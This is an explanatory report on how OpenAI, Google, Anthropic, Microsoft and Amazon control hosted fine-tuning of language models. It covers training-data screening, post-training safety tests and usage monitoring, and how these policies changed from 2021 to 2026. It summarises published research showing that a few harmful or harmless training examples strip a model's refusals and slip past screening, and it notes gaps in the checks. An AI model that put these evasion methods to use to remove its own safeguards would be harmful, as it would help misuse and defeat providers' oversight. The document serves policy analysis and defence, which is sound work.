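# Fine-tuning access policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and cloud platforms

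## How a hosted fine-tuning service works and what a provider can control

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a customer's own examples or grading rules. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Businesses fine-tune language models to sort documents into their own categories, handle nuance in translation or get answers in a fixed format. Fine-tuning can also save money, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, because it lets a small, cheap model do a narrow job that would otherwise need a larger one.

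OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are mostly closed models, which customers can use only through a provider's service. Several companies let customers train such models through a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer supplies the data, and the provider trains, stores and runs the resulting model, so the weights never leave the provider. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, providers have to decide who may do it, on which models and with what checks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have set different policies, and some have changed theirs more than once since 2021.

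### One job from start to finish

OpenAI's service is one example, although the company had closed it to new users by June 2026. The customer first chooses a base model, meaning the provider's model before the customer's training, and then prepares a training file. Each line of the file holds one example, consisting of a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The company's sample job trains GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to answer questions about the weather by calling a lookup tool. The file contains ten questions, each about a different American city and paired with the correct tool call.

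The customer uploads the training file, names the base model and starts the job. In OpenAI's published sample record, training takes about 15 minutes and makes ten passes through the data. The customer then receives an identifier, a short string that starts with "ft:" and the name of the base model. Requests with this identifier go to the tuned model through the same interface that serves every other OpenAI model. The customer never receives the model's weights. Customers who use Microsoft's hosted fine-tuning on Azure cannot download their tuned models either, and only the customer who tuned a model may use it.

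The weather job is a case of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. Google Cloud describes the process as adjusting the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the answers in the file. For a language model, this usually means going through the desired answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, the error for that token is −log p, and training reduces the sum of these errors. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes low-rank adaptation, which makes the job faster and cheaper by training a much smaller set of parameters instead of adjusting every weight.

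Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the fixed answers with a grader, a scoring rule that the customer defines. The model produces several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that fills in security questionnaires for a fictional company. Half of the score depends on whether the model chose the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half on how a second AI model rates the explanation from 0 to 1. The method can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time, so it cannot teach a task on which every answer scores zero.

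### Why later training can weaken refusals

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, which includes material on weapons, fraud and malicious software. Its developer then trains it to decline dangerous requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells models from many developers, warns customers that these refusals vary between model families and between versions of the same model. Refusal is a learned behaviour that depends on the same weights a customer's training changes, and no separate, locked part of the model preserves it.

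Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested how easily fine-tuning overrides a model's safeguards and reported the results in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service, as well as Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model with downloadable weights. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, overrode many of the safeguards in both models. The tuned models complied with many kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered. The researchers inferred that the training had removed a general restraint on existing abilities rather than taught the models new ones.

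They also found that the damage can happen by accident. After training on popular research datasets with nothing harmful in them, the models answered more harmful requests than before, though the effect was smaller. Both models are now old and the exact figures apply only to them, but the finding changes what a provider has to look for, since a customer with no bad intentions can produce an unsafe model.

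Azure also sets its minimum at 10 training examples, and Microsoft tells its customers that this is too few to influence a model's responses noticeably. This seems to conflict with the Stanford result, but both are probably right. Ten examples are too few to teach a model a company's filing system well, but removing a refusal may take much less training than building a skill. If so, requiring a minimum number of examples offers little protection.

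### Six points of control

A provider that hosts the training can decide who may train, which base models are available for tuning, what data it accepts, which training methods it offers, whether a tuned model must pass a test, and how it monitors the model's use.

A provider can control who may train. Access ranges from self-serve, which is open to any paying customer without individual approval, to gated, which requires an application, an identity check or an invitation. In May 2026, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 only as a private preview. Gated access lets a provider turn away people who will not identify themselves or whom it has already banned, and gives it a known customer to hold responsible later. Gating does not prevent accidental damage, and an application form can do little to stop someone who has a plausible business and does not disclose their plans.

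Restricting the base models limits how capable a model can be if its refusals fail, but it does not detect misuse. In August 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 for new work, while the newest models on its fine-tuning list dated from April 2025. The only Anthropic model in the June 2026 list in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Google's practice looks less restrictive, at least for its faster models, since the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. The restriction covers both careless and malicious customers, but it also keeps everyone else from fine-tuning the more capable models. An older model without refusals can still write hate speech or help with a fraud.

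Data screening, the automated inspection of a training file before training starts, catches openly harmful examples. Microsoft says that an Azure job fails if the file contains harmful content above a set severity, and the customer receives a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. OpenAI screens reinforcement files when the customer starts a job, and the customer can then reuse an approved file without delay. However, Stanford HAI reported that fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag could still produce a model that answered a broad range of harmful requests. A screen that checks examples one by one has no obvious way to detect a file whose harmful effect comes from the examples combined.

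Screening also produces false positives, harmless data that a check blocks. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described one on Microsoft's support forum. An organisation wanted to train a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, but Azure rejected its training file for violent content. The organisation could not delete the flagged examples because the task required them. Microsoft had already allowed it to change the content filters on its finished models, but that permission did not cover the training check.

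What a provider can inspect depends on the training method. Files for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization both show the answers the customer wants. In direct preference optimization, the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt. In reinforcement fine-tuning, much of what the customer wants is defined in the grader, and the prompts may reveal little about which answers will score well. A provider can decline to offer reinforcement fine-tuning or offer it on only a few models, as OpenAI did when it limited the method to o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Such limits apply equally to a hospital's grader and a criminal's, and supervised training alone was enough to produce the Stanford results.

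Post-training evaluation is the provider's safety test of a tuned model before the customer may use it. Unlike data screening, it examines the tuned model itself, so it can catch damage whether the cause was malice, accident or a file that looked innocent. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories of harm and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them. It also screens the intermediate version that a customer gets by pausing a reinforcement job. Without that check, a customer could easily avoid the test by pausing the job. Customers often run their own evaluations for other purposes. The optional one in Google Cloud's instructions, for example, scores qualities such as fluency.

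A model may answer the questions in such a test safely but behave differently on subjects or styles of request that the test leaves out. If the pass mark tolerates some failures, some weakened models will also pass. The results can also be unstable. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed the safety test, although an earlier model with the same data and settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence.

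Monitoring a model's use is the last control and the only one that deals with what people actually do with it. The provider's usage policy also binds users of tuned models. Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time, for base and tuned models alike, and looks for recurring patterns of abuse. Automated systems review suspicious samples, and authorised employees may read them too, unless Microsoft has approved the customer for reduced monitoring. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that stops harmful output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. Filters therefore do not repair a weakened model, but they stay in place after a customer's training. Monitoring often detects misuse only after the first harmful answer, and it will miss misuse that looks like ordinary work, such as a request for code with an innocent explanation.

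### Open-weight models

None of the six controls applies after someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and train. The developer does not see who trains the model, what data they use or what prompts it receives, and cannot require a test. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot turn the model off.

Cloud companies also offer hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced it for OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese Qwen models. The platform can apply its checks to those jobs, but a customer who dislikes the checks can fine-tune the same weights elsewhere. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* explains that customers who download a model choose where to run it.

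Stanford HAI argued that fine-tuning services bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk, because in its experiments the safeguards of both were equally cheap to remove. That holds for the model's own refusals, but the experiments measured how tuned models answered harmful requests, not whether a provider would notice a customer who kept making them. A provider can still cut off such a customer. How much closed models differ in risk from open ones after fine-tuning therefore depends on how well the provider uses its six controls.

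### Developers and cloud platforms

Customers can buy fine-tuning from a model's developer or from a cloud platform that hosts the model. OpenAI has sold it directly. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on Azure, and Amazon sells fine-tuning of its own and other developers' models on Amazon Bedrock. Google both develops Gemini and owns Google Cloud, where customers tune it.

When a model's developer and the platform are different companies, the platform hosts the model and does most of the monitoring. Microsoft runs the models on its own servers, with no live connection to their developers, and does not give OpenAI access to customers' prompts or training data. Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. AWS says developers therefore cannot see the logs or customers' prompts.

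The developer's rules still apply when a cloud platform hosts its model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to follow that platform's policies as well as their agreement with Anthropic. AWS applies its own responsible-AI policy to third-party models, and its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that a seller's licence may add further terms. A use of a tuned model that one company permits may therefore break the other's policy.

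The platform mainly handles enforcement, since it has the data. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that Amazon's automated checks look for violations of both its own policies and the model developer's, and that they may cover tuned models. It also stated that a fine-tuning job could fail because the model's responses conflicted with the developer's terms, and that Amazon might still bill the customer for it. A November 2026 version for AWS's European cloud still says Amazon enforces both sets of rules but no longer mentions tuned models. Some developers also keep a role in enforcement. Microsoft's terms give the image-model developer Black Forest Labs the right to enforce its own conditions against Azure customers, and Anthropic reserves the right to retain and review the inputs and outputs of designated models, even when customers use them through another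 company's cloud.

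## 2021 to mid-2024: automated data screening, the first published attacks and GPT-4 by application

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning to customers in 2021, its main safeguard was reviewing the product each customer wanted to build. It added automated screening of training data two years later, when it began offering fine-tuning of a model it had trained to refuse dangerous requests.

### Review of customers' products

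OpenAI had set up the review for GPT-3, the language model that it began to offer outside developers in June 2020. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and OpenAI had not trained it to decline anything. The company therefore tried to control misuse by requiring every product to pass a review before it went live. Reviewers asked how risky and how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They were most wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A customer could lower the risk by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting the product to certain topics.

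OpenAI's review form asked for a video of the product handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. Customers also had to state how much text a user could enter and receive, and describe safeguards such as rate limits and content filters. OpenAI usually replied within two business days and rejected some products.

Fine-tuning came under the same system. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, a 2021 forum announcement, let everyone with access to GPT-3 fine-tune its three smaller versions, Ada, Babbage and Curie. To tune Davinci, the largest, customers had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided on access from their answers. One customer whose product had already passed review asked whether adding a fine-tuned model meant a second review. OpenAI replied that, early in the beta, it wanted everyone to get in touch before release, partly to discuss safety questions and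 partly to give feedback.

Fine-tuned models did not yet look like a separate safety problem. In *Beyond Few Shot Learning*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, one participant wrote that the standard content filter should work for tuned models too, and offered to take the question to the safety team. The same person doubted that anyone could trace toxic output to the fine-tuning rather than to the original model. This view was reasonable for GPT-3 because, although a customer could train it to produce one kind of harmful text more reliably, it had no trained refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

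On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for GPT-3, crediting progress on its safeguards. It continued to review products before they went live. It also banned some kinds of content outright, including adult content, because its systems could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) announced that all customers could fine-tune GPT-3. A customer ran one command with a training file and could use the tuned model as soon as training ended. OpenAI did not describe any inspection of the file or safety test of the tuned model. One early customer, Keeper Tax, which finds tax write-offs for freelancers, added about 500 examples to its training data every week, so checking each new version would have meant about 50 reviews a year for that customer alone.

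OpenAI then phased out the product review. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that the company had caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not prepared for. It had worried most about political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Some early precautions did little. For instance, a pilot study found that capping the length of GPT-3's output, which was meant to hinder disinformation, had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. Such experience favours monitoring what customers do over predicting it from a form.

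From 25 October 2022 OpenAI's customers no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their products, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). OpenAI would instead look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. In March 2023 its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that better automated monitoring had made it possible to drop the review. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported a second reason, that the company had approved the overwhelming majority of products anyway. The review may have put off people who expected to fail, but for nearly every customer who applied, it delayed a product that would be approved. OpenAI's explanation rested on its own monitoring and approval figures, and nobody had yet published an attack on its fine-tuning service.

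### Screening of training data from August 2023

OpenAI no longer reviewed customers' products when it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model behind ChatGPT, and unlike GPT-3, OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A customer's fine-tuning could now remove those refusals.

OpenAI began running every training file through its Moderation API, which sorts text into categories of harm, and a second moderation system powered by GPT-4, then its flagship model. The two systems screened for examples that conflicted with the company's safety standards. OpenAI said the purpose was "to preserve the default model's safety features" through the fine-tuning process.

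OpenAI therefore knew before any attack was published that a customer's training could weaken refusals, and it launched the service with a safeguard against this. The published attacks cannot explain why screening began, but they show a gap in its design. OpenAI wanted to protect how the model behaved, but it inspected only the data, and its launch announcement mentioned no safety test of the tuned model. Post-training evaluation came later. Screening the data could work only if harmful models came from visibly harmful files and the screen caught those files.

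Access was self-serve. Training cost $0.008 per thousand tokens, so OpenAI's example job, three passes through 100,000 tokens of data, cost $2.40. Customers in the private beta had used fine-tuning to make the model always answer in German, keep to a strict output format or write in a brand's tone. Some had shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training instructions into the model. OpenAI also reported that a tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model, could equal or beat GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks.

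According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by 4 April 2024. If that means at least 200,000, customers were producing almost 900 tuned models a day on average. The old review process, with its videos and two-day replies, could not have kept up, so most safeguards for a self-serve product of this size had to be automatic.

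The remaining GPT-3 customers also had to move to the new service. OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-3 models and the old interface for tuning them. It offered two replacement models, which customers could tune through the same system as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The first published attacks and OpenAI's replies

On 5 October 2023, about six weeks after the launch, a team from Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM published the research that Stanford HAI's policy brief later summarised. The team overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20, a twelfth of the cost of OpenAI's own example training job.

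The original paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, also reports that the researchers shared their results with OpenAI before publication. As far as they knew, none of their experiments had triggered the screening or any other safety measure on the fine-tuning service. This is a more serious failure than missing a file that looks innocent, because some of the training examples were openly harmful, and the screening was meant to catch those.

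No change on record at OpenAI can be matched to this paper alone. Qi and colleagues wrote that the company might introduce safeguards after the disclosure and the discussions that followed, and warned that other researchers might then be unable to reproduce the results, but they named no particular safeguard. OpenAI did not mention the paper when it announced its next changes to fine-tuning a month later, and the policy brief of January 2024 does not report a specific fix.

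A second paper, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), showed in November that fine-tuning could remove GPT-4's refusals too. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings to train a model how to respond, including when to refuse.) OpenAI did not yet sell fine-tuning of GPT-4, but the researchers had access because they were working with the company on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

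OpenAI's response is on record, though the account comes from the researchers and not the company. After the researchers disclosed their findings, OpenAI introduced a set of safeguards. When they repeated the experiment, they found that OpenAI now filtered some harmful prompts, which made the model's refusals harder to remove. Their own training examples still got through, and the weakness was still open when the paper came out. Although it only partly repaired the existing screen, this is the clearest case from the period of a change that followed from an attack.

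In December, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), most of them at the research organisation FAR AI, found in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* that small sets of training examples, harmful or harmless, could remove core safeguards from GPT-4. Most earlier research on attacks had assumed that the attacker either held the model's weights or could only send it text. Pelrine and colleagues argued that real commercial services fall between these two cases because they give customers some influence over the model beyond prompts, and that each function a provider adds can open a new weakness. On this view, a provider cannot assume that safeguards that withstand prompts will also withstand training.

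The GPT-4 results showed that a stronger model with more safety training could also lose its refusals through fine-tuning. The October paper had left this open because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a cheap, older model. However, the results did not show that the public could remove GPT-4's refusals, since almost nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune it at the time.

Stanford HAI suggested that, besides screening data and filtering answers, providers could repeat the base model's safety training after the customer had finished fine-tuning, and developers could remove harmful material from the pre-training text. The brief said that none of these measures was foolproof and that more advanced attacks could already get past many of them. It also warned that screening every file means the provider inspects honest customers' data too, if only by machine.

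One of the researchers, Peter Henderson, was also working with a different group at Stanford on a more ambitious defence. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) called it a "self-destructing model". The developer prepares the model so that later training it for a harmful task gives an attacker little more than starting from scratch would. The idea had worked in one constrained setting, and the researchers described the field as very young. OpenAI could not have put it into a commercial product that winter.

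The brief's simplest recommendation was to warn customers that a base model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Its example was a company that tunes a model for a school app and does not realise that the training has also removed safety measures. Such a warning requires no filter and addresses the accidental damage that screening is worst at preventing. The brief also recommended giving customers tools to restore safeguards after training, which would require companies to share methods that most kept private. It called for legal protection for researchers who test models responsibly, and for guidelines on what they should publish.

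OpenAI had maintained that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk if their providers excluded high-risk uses, checked for possible misuse and took reasonable precautions. The brief argued that a company that sells fine-tuning lets customers undo some of those precautions, so a regulator who examines only the base model misses the versions people will use.

OpenAI's next large update to the service, in April 2024, did not publicly adopt any of these proposals. Its six new features included saved copies of the model from each pass through the data, a tool for comparing models side by side, more detailed measurements and more control over training settings, but no safety checks. OpenAI may have improved its filters without announcing it, since disclosing what they catch could help attackers. But the publicly known protections for GPT-3.5 Turbo were the same in spring 2024 as at the launch.

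### GPT-4 by application

OpenAI announced its first terms for tuning GPT-4 on 6 November 2023, at its DevDay developer conference. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) described an "experimental access program" limited to developers who were actively tuning GPT-3.5, who would see an option to apply in the part of OpenAI's website where they managed their training jobs. Applicants filled in a form about what they wanted to use a tuned GPT-4 for, and OpenAI promised to tell them when the product was ready for wider use. Applying did not guarantee an answer, and some developers who asked for access at the start were left waiting.

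With this form, OpenAI again asked customers about their plans, a year after it had stopped doing so for ordinary products. The new requirement was narrower than the old review, applying to only one training service for one model. Customers had to describe their intended use before they had built anything, so OpenAI had no finished product to examine and no demonstration of how the product handled inappropriate input.

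OpenAI gave two reasons for restricting access to GPT-4 fine-tuning: quality and safety. Early results suggested that meaningful improvements took more work with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, where the gains had been substantial. The company mentioned safety only in the sentence about who could apply, which began "As quality and safety for GPT-4 fine-tuning improves". It did not say what was unsafe or refer to any research.

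On the same day OpenAI announced a separate Custom Models programme, which it called "very limited (and expensive)". Selected organisations would work with a dedicated group of OpenAI researchers to adapt GPT-4 to a particular field. The researchers could change every step of the model's training, for example by training it further on large amounts of specialist text and then using reinforcement learning designed for the customer's work. The programme was meant for organisations with billions of tokens of their own data, and each would have sole use of its model.

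Press coverage sometimes confused the experimental GPT-4 fine-tuning programme with Custom Models. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 fine-tuning started at $2 million and required at least a billion tokens of data. Those figures fit Custom Models, which OpenAI had described as providing exclusive models to selected companies with billions of tokens of data. OpenAI announced no such threshold for the experimental programme, whose applicants were ordinary developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through the website.

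In April 2024 OpenAI added assisted fine-tuning to its Custom Models programme. Its technical staff help customers prepare data, set up evaluations and use training methods unavailable in the self-serve product. SK Telecom, a South Korean operator with more than 30 million subscribers, spent several weeks with OpenAI tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. The tuned model's conversation summaries were 35% better in quality than the original GPT-4's, and it was 33% more accurate at recognising what callers wanted.

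For customers who needed more than that, OpenAI offered fully custom-trained models. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, had already tried better prompts, document search and fine-tuning, but none gave the model enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal data and used feedback from lawyers. Lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

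These projects have a safety benefit that OpenAI did not advertise. Its staff know the customer, see the purpose of the work and help to run the training, so a hidden attempt to remove safeguards would be difficult and very expensive. But each project takes weeks of expert labour, so OpenAI could work this way with SK Telecom and Harvey but not with the thousands of organisations that were tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for a few dollars at a time.

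### Did the attacks cause the application requirement?

The dates make a connection between the first published attack and OpenAI's application requirement plausible. In August 2023 OpenAI promised GPT-4 fine-tuning for that autumn without mentioning applications. Researchers published the first attack on 5 October, after warning the company privately, and Stanford publicised the findings again on 2 November. On 6 November OpenAI announced that customers would have to apply, and said safety was among the things that had to improve.

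The November paper, on GPT-4 itself, may matter more than the October one. OpenAI had received the findings and changed its filters before the paper came out. When it drew up the programme, it may well have known that fine-tuning could remove GPT-4's refusals and that its screening did not reliably prevent this, which would be a strong reason to keep the number of users small. In that case, the company would have learned of the problem from testing it had taken part in, and would have known about it even if nobody had published anything.

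Several facts point to other causes. OpenAI had often started with a restricted group. GPT-3 and fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo both began as private betas. In 2021, customers had to fill in a form to tune Davinci, while the smaller GPT-3 models were open to everyone, and in 2023 GPT-4 was on sale for about four months before all developers could use it. In its March 2022 review of lessons, OpenAI listed starting with a small user base among its standard precautions. An application form for the most capable model was therefore to be expected with or without an attack. The promise made in August is weak evidence against this, because OpenAI had given a season for the launch and had never said that access would be self-serve.

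The quality problem alone could also explain why OpenAI limited access. If tuning GPT-4 brought little improvement, a general launch would have sold customers an expensive service that disappointed many of them. The choice of applicants fits this explanation well, because developers who were already tuning GPT-3.5 had data and experience and could tell OpenAI whether the results were any better. Requiring applicants to be active fine-tuning customers was a weak safety test, since anyone could become one for a few dollars.

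OpenAI's treatment of GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to reconcile with the idea that the October paper drove its decisions. The researchers had attacked that model through the public service, yet it stayed open to any paying customer. At DevDay OpenAI even cut the price of using tuned versions, by three quarters for input and by more than 60% for output. A company alarmed by the paper would hardly have encouraged more people to use the affected product. Still, OpenAI could have judged that a GPT-3.5 without refusals was a tolerable risk and that a GPT-4 without refusals was not, because the stronger model could help more with a harmful task.

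OpenAI's own statement shows that safety was part of the decision, but the timing does not establish whether the published attacks added to its existing concerns. In August, the company was already worried enough about fine-tuning to screen every file. It was also helping to test GPT-4 for the same weakness, and it had a commercial reason to wait. OpenAI has not published any plan for the GPT-4 programme dated before the researchers first contacted it, which would show that the attacks were not needed to explain why access was by application. Nor has it published any plan for self-serve access that it abandoned in October, which would be good evidence that the attacks were needed to explain it.

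## OpenAI from August 2024: open access to GPT-4o and checks on data and tuned models

On 20 August 2024, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of its new flagship model, GPT-4o, to every developer on a paid usage tier. Nine months earlier, it had announced that customers would have to apply to tune GPT-4. For GPT-4o, developers did not have to apply or explain what they were building. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), they could choose the model from a menu and start a job that day.

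Training GPT-4o cost $25 per million tokens, about three times the launch price for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three passes through 100,000 tokens of data therefore cost $7.50. Until 23 September that much training was free, because OpenAI gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day. The daily allowance for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, was two million.

The risk was public knowledge by then, more than ten months after researchers published the first attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

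In November 2023 OpenAI had cited quality and safety as its reasons for restricting GPT-4. By August 2024 it had results on quality from a couple of months of testing GPT-4o fine-tuning with selected partners. One partner, Cosine, tuned the model on examples of software engineers at work and scored a then-record 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Another, Distyl, ranked first on a benchmark for turning questions into database queries.

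OpenAI wrote that it had put "layered safety mitigations" in place, such as continuously running automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitoring usage to make sure that customers' products followed its usage policies. OpenAI had not mentioned the evaluations in its earlier public descriptions of the service.

Testing the tuned model fills the gap that the 2023 attacks exposed, and those attacks may well have prompted the test. But OpenAI cited no research, and it had reason to add a test anyway because it was about to let any paying customer fine-tune its best model.

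"Continuously" could mean that OpenAI kept retesting models already in use, or only that it tested each new model after training. OpenAI's later documentation and customers' job records describe a single test at the end of training. If OpenAI does not repeat the test, only usage monitoring, of the two safeguards, still applies after a model passes.

OpenAI published no results for either safeguard. Almost a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers, recorded that safety mitigations were in place for OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4o and o4-mini. It used the same sentence for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The entry confirms that the safeguards existed but doesn't show how well they worked.

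### The order of the checks

A job record from February 2026 shows when the checks take place. A customer tuning GPT-4.1 mini posted it in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI's system validated the training and validation files in seven seconds, then trained the model for 47 minutes. It began evaluating the tuned model against OpenAI's usage policies immediately after creating it.

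In this case the evaluation broke down. The system retried it twice, reported an internal error each time, and marked the whole job as failed. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* describes the same failure in three jobs that another customer ran on two base models in May 2026. Failing the job is the cautious choice, because the alternative is to release an untested model, but it lets a fault in OpenAI's test stop honest customers from getting a model, whatever their data contain.

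### Screening of the training file

OpenAI has screened training files since August 2023, but it does not publish which model it now uses to do so. Its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning includes a sample job record from 8 May 2025. According to the June 2026 version of the guide, training files for this method must also pass an automated screen "for product safety reasons".

OpenAI screens training data only when a fine-tuning job starts, so a customer can prepare and upload a large dataset without learning that OpenAI will reject it. A reinforcement fine-tuning file can hold up to 50,000 examples, and larger files take longer to screen.

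OpenAI also screens the test file, which can hold up to 1,000 examples. During a reinforcement fine-tuning job, the model answers the test prompts at intervals and the customer can read the answers, so the screen limits what customers can ask a partly trained model before it has passed a safety test. Screening the test file does little to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the model does not learn from it.

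OpenAI extended GPT-4o fine-tuning to images on 1 October 2024 (*Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API*, 2024). According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans images before training too. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Fine-tuning* guide from that autumn lists people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, as content the scan excluded. These exclusions look like precautions against training a model to recognise individuals or get past CAPTCHAs, and have little to do with refusals.

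OpenAI dropped offending images and trained on the rest, although a job could still fail if OpenAI dropped too many. This had happened to a customer by 2 October, when trenton.dambrowitz (2024), in *Vision Finetuning failure*, pointed them to a thread that an OpenAI employee had started. With text, OpenAI rejects the whole file. According to the error message, the file either contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to produce a model whose answers would violate them.

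"Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples. If a single flag were enough to reject a file, even an accurate screen could reject almost every large harmless dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that a screen wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless lines and that its errors are independent. A harmless file of n lines then passes with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 95% for 50 lines, 37% for 1,000 lines and 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 lines.

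If the screen allows up to five flagged lines, the harmless file of 1,000 lines, which should produce one false flag on average, passes 99.9% of the time. The file of 10,000 lines should produce ten, so it passes only about 7% of the time. Setting the limit as a share of the file would solve this. At 0.5%, the larger file could have 50 flagged lines and would almost always pass. OpenAI has not published whether its limit is a number of lines or a share of the file, or what the limit is.

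Real errors are not independent, because the lines in a file usually resemble each other. A file of political insults collected for research may produce hundreds of false flags, while a file of weather questions may produce none. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many false flags a particular customer will get.

A provider that accepts training files with a few flagged examples, to allow for false flags, will also accept files with a few harmful examples. Ten harmful examples were enough to override many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Changing the limit on flagged examples cannot fully remove this trade-off, which is a good reason to test the tuned model as well.

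### The test of the tuned model

When training ends, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories. OpenAI lists them without grouping them, but they fall into five areas.

| Area | Categories | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and extremism | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening; propaganda | Hatred of protected groups, with or without threats; threatening harassment of anyone; praise or help for ideologies that OpenAI's policies rule out |
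| Violence and self-harm | violence; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Depictions of death, violence or injury; statements by people who are harming themselves or plan to; encouragement or instructions for self-harm |
| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors | Content meant to arouse, apart from sex education; any sexual content that includes someone under 18 |
| Crime and advice | illicit; advice | Instructions for illicit acts; advice that violates OpenAI's policies |
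| Sensitive data | sensitive; highly-sensitive | Data that violate OpenAI's policies, at two levels of sensitivity |

Nine of the 13 categories also appear, with the same definitions, in the public Moderation API, as OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows. The other four are advice, propaganda, sensitive and highly-sensitive. OpenAI defines these mainly as content that violates its policies, so a customer who fails one of them learns little about what to change. Malicious software and weapons have no category of their own. "Illicit" probably covers some requests for them, and one of the four vaguer categories may cover others.

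OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each category and blocks a model that misses any of them. It keeps both the thresholds and the test prompts secret. Keeping the prompts secret makes sense, because a customer who knew them could train a model to refuse only those. Publishing the thresholds would be less risky and would let outsiders judge how much weakening OpenAI accepts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each category has 200 test prompts and that a model must answer at least 95% of them safely, which allows ten unsafe answers per category. Model A gives seven unsafe answers in every category, 91 in total, and passes. Model B gives 13 in the illicit category and none in the others. OpenAI's rule would block Model B, although it gave only a seventh as many unsafe answers as Model A.

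Separate thresholds are therefore more likely to catch damage concentrated in one category than slight damage spread across many. This makes sense for detecting a model that someone has trained for one harmful purpose, but it works less well for accidental damage, which may be slight and widespread.

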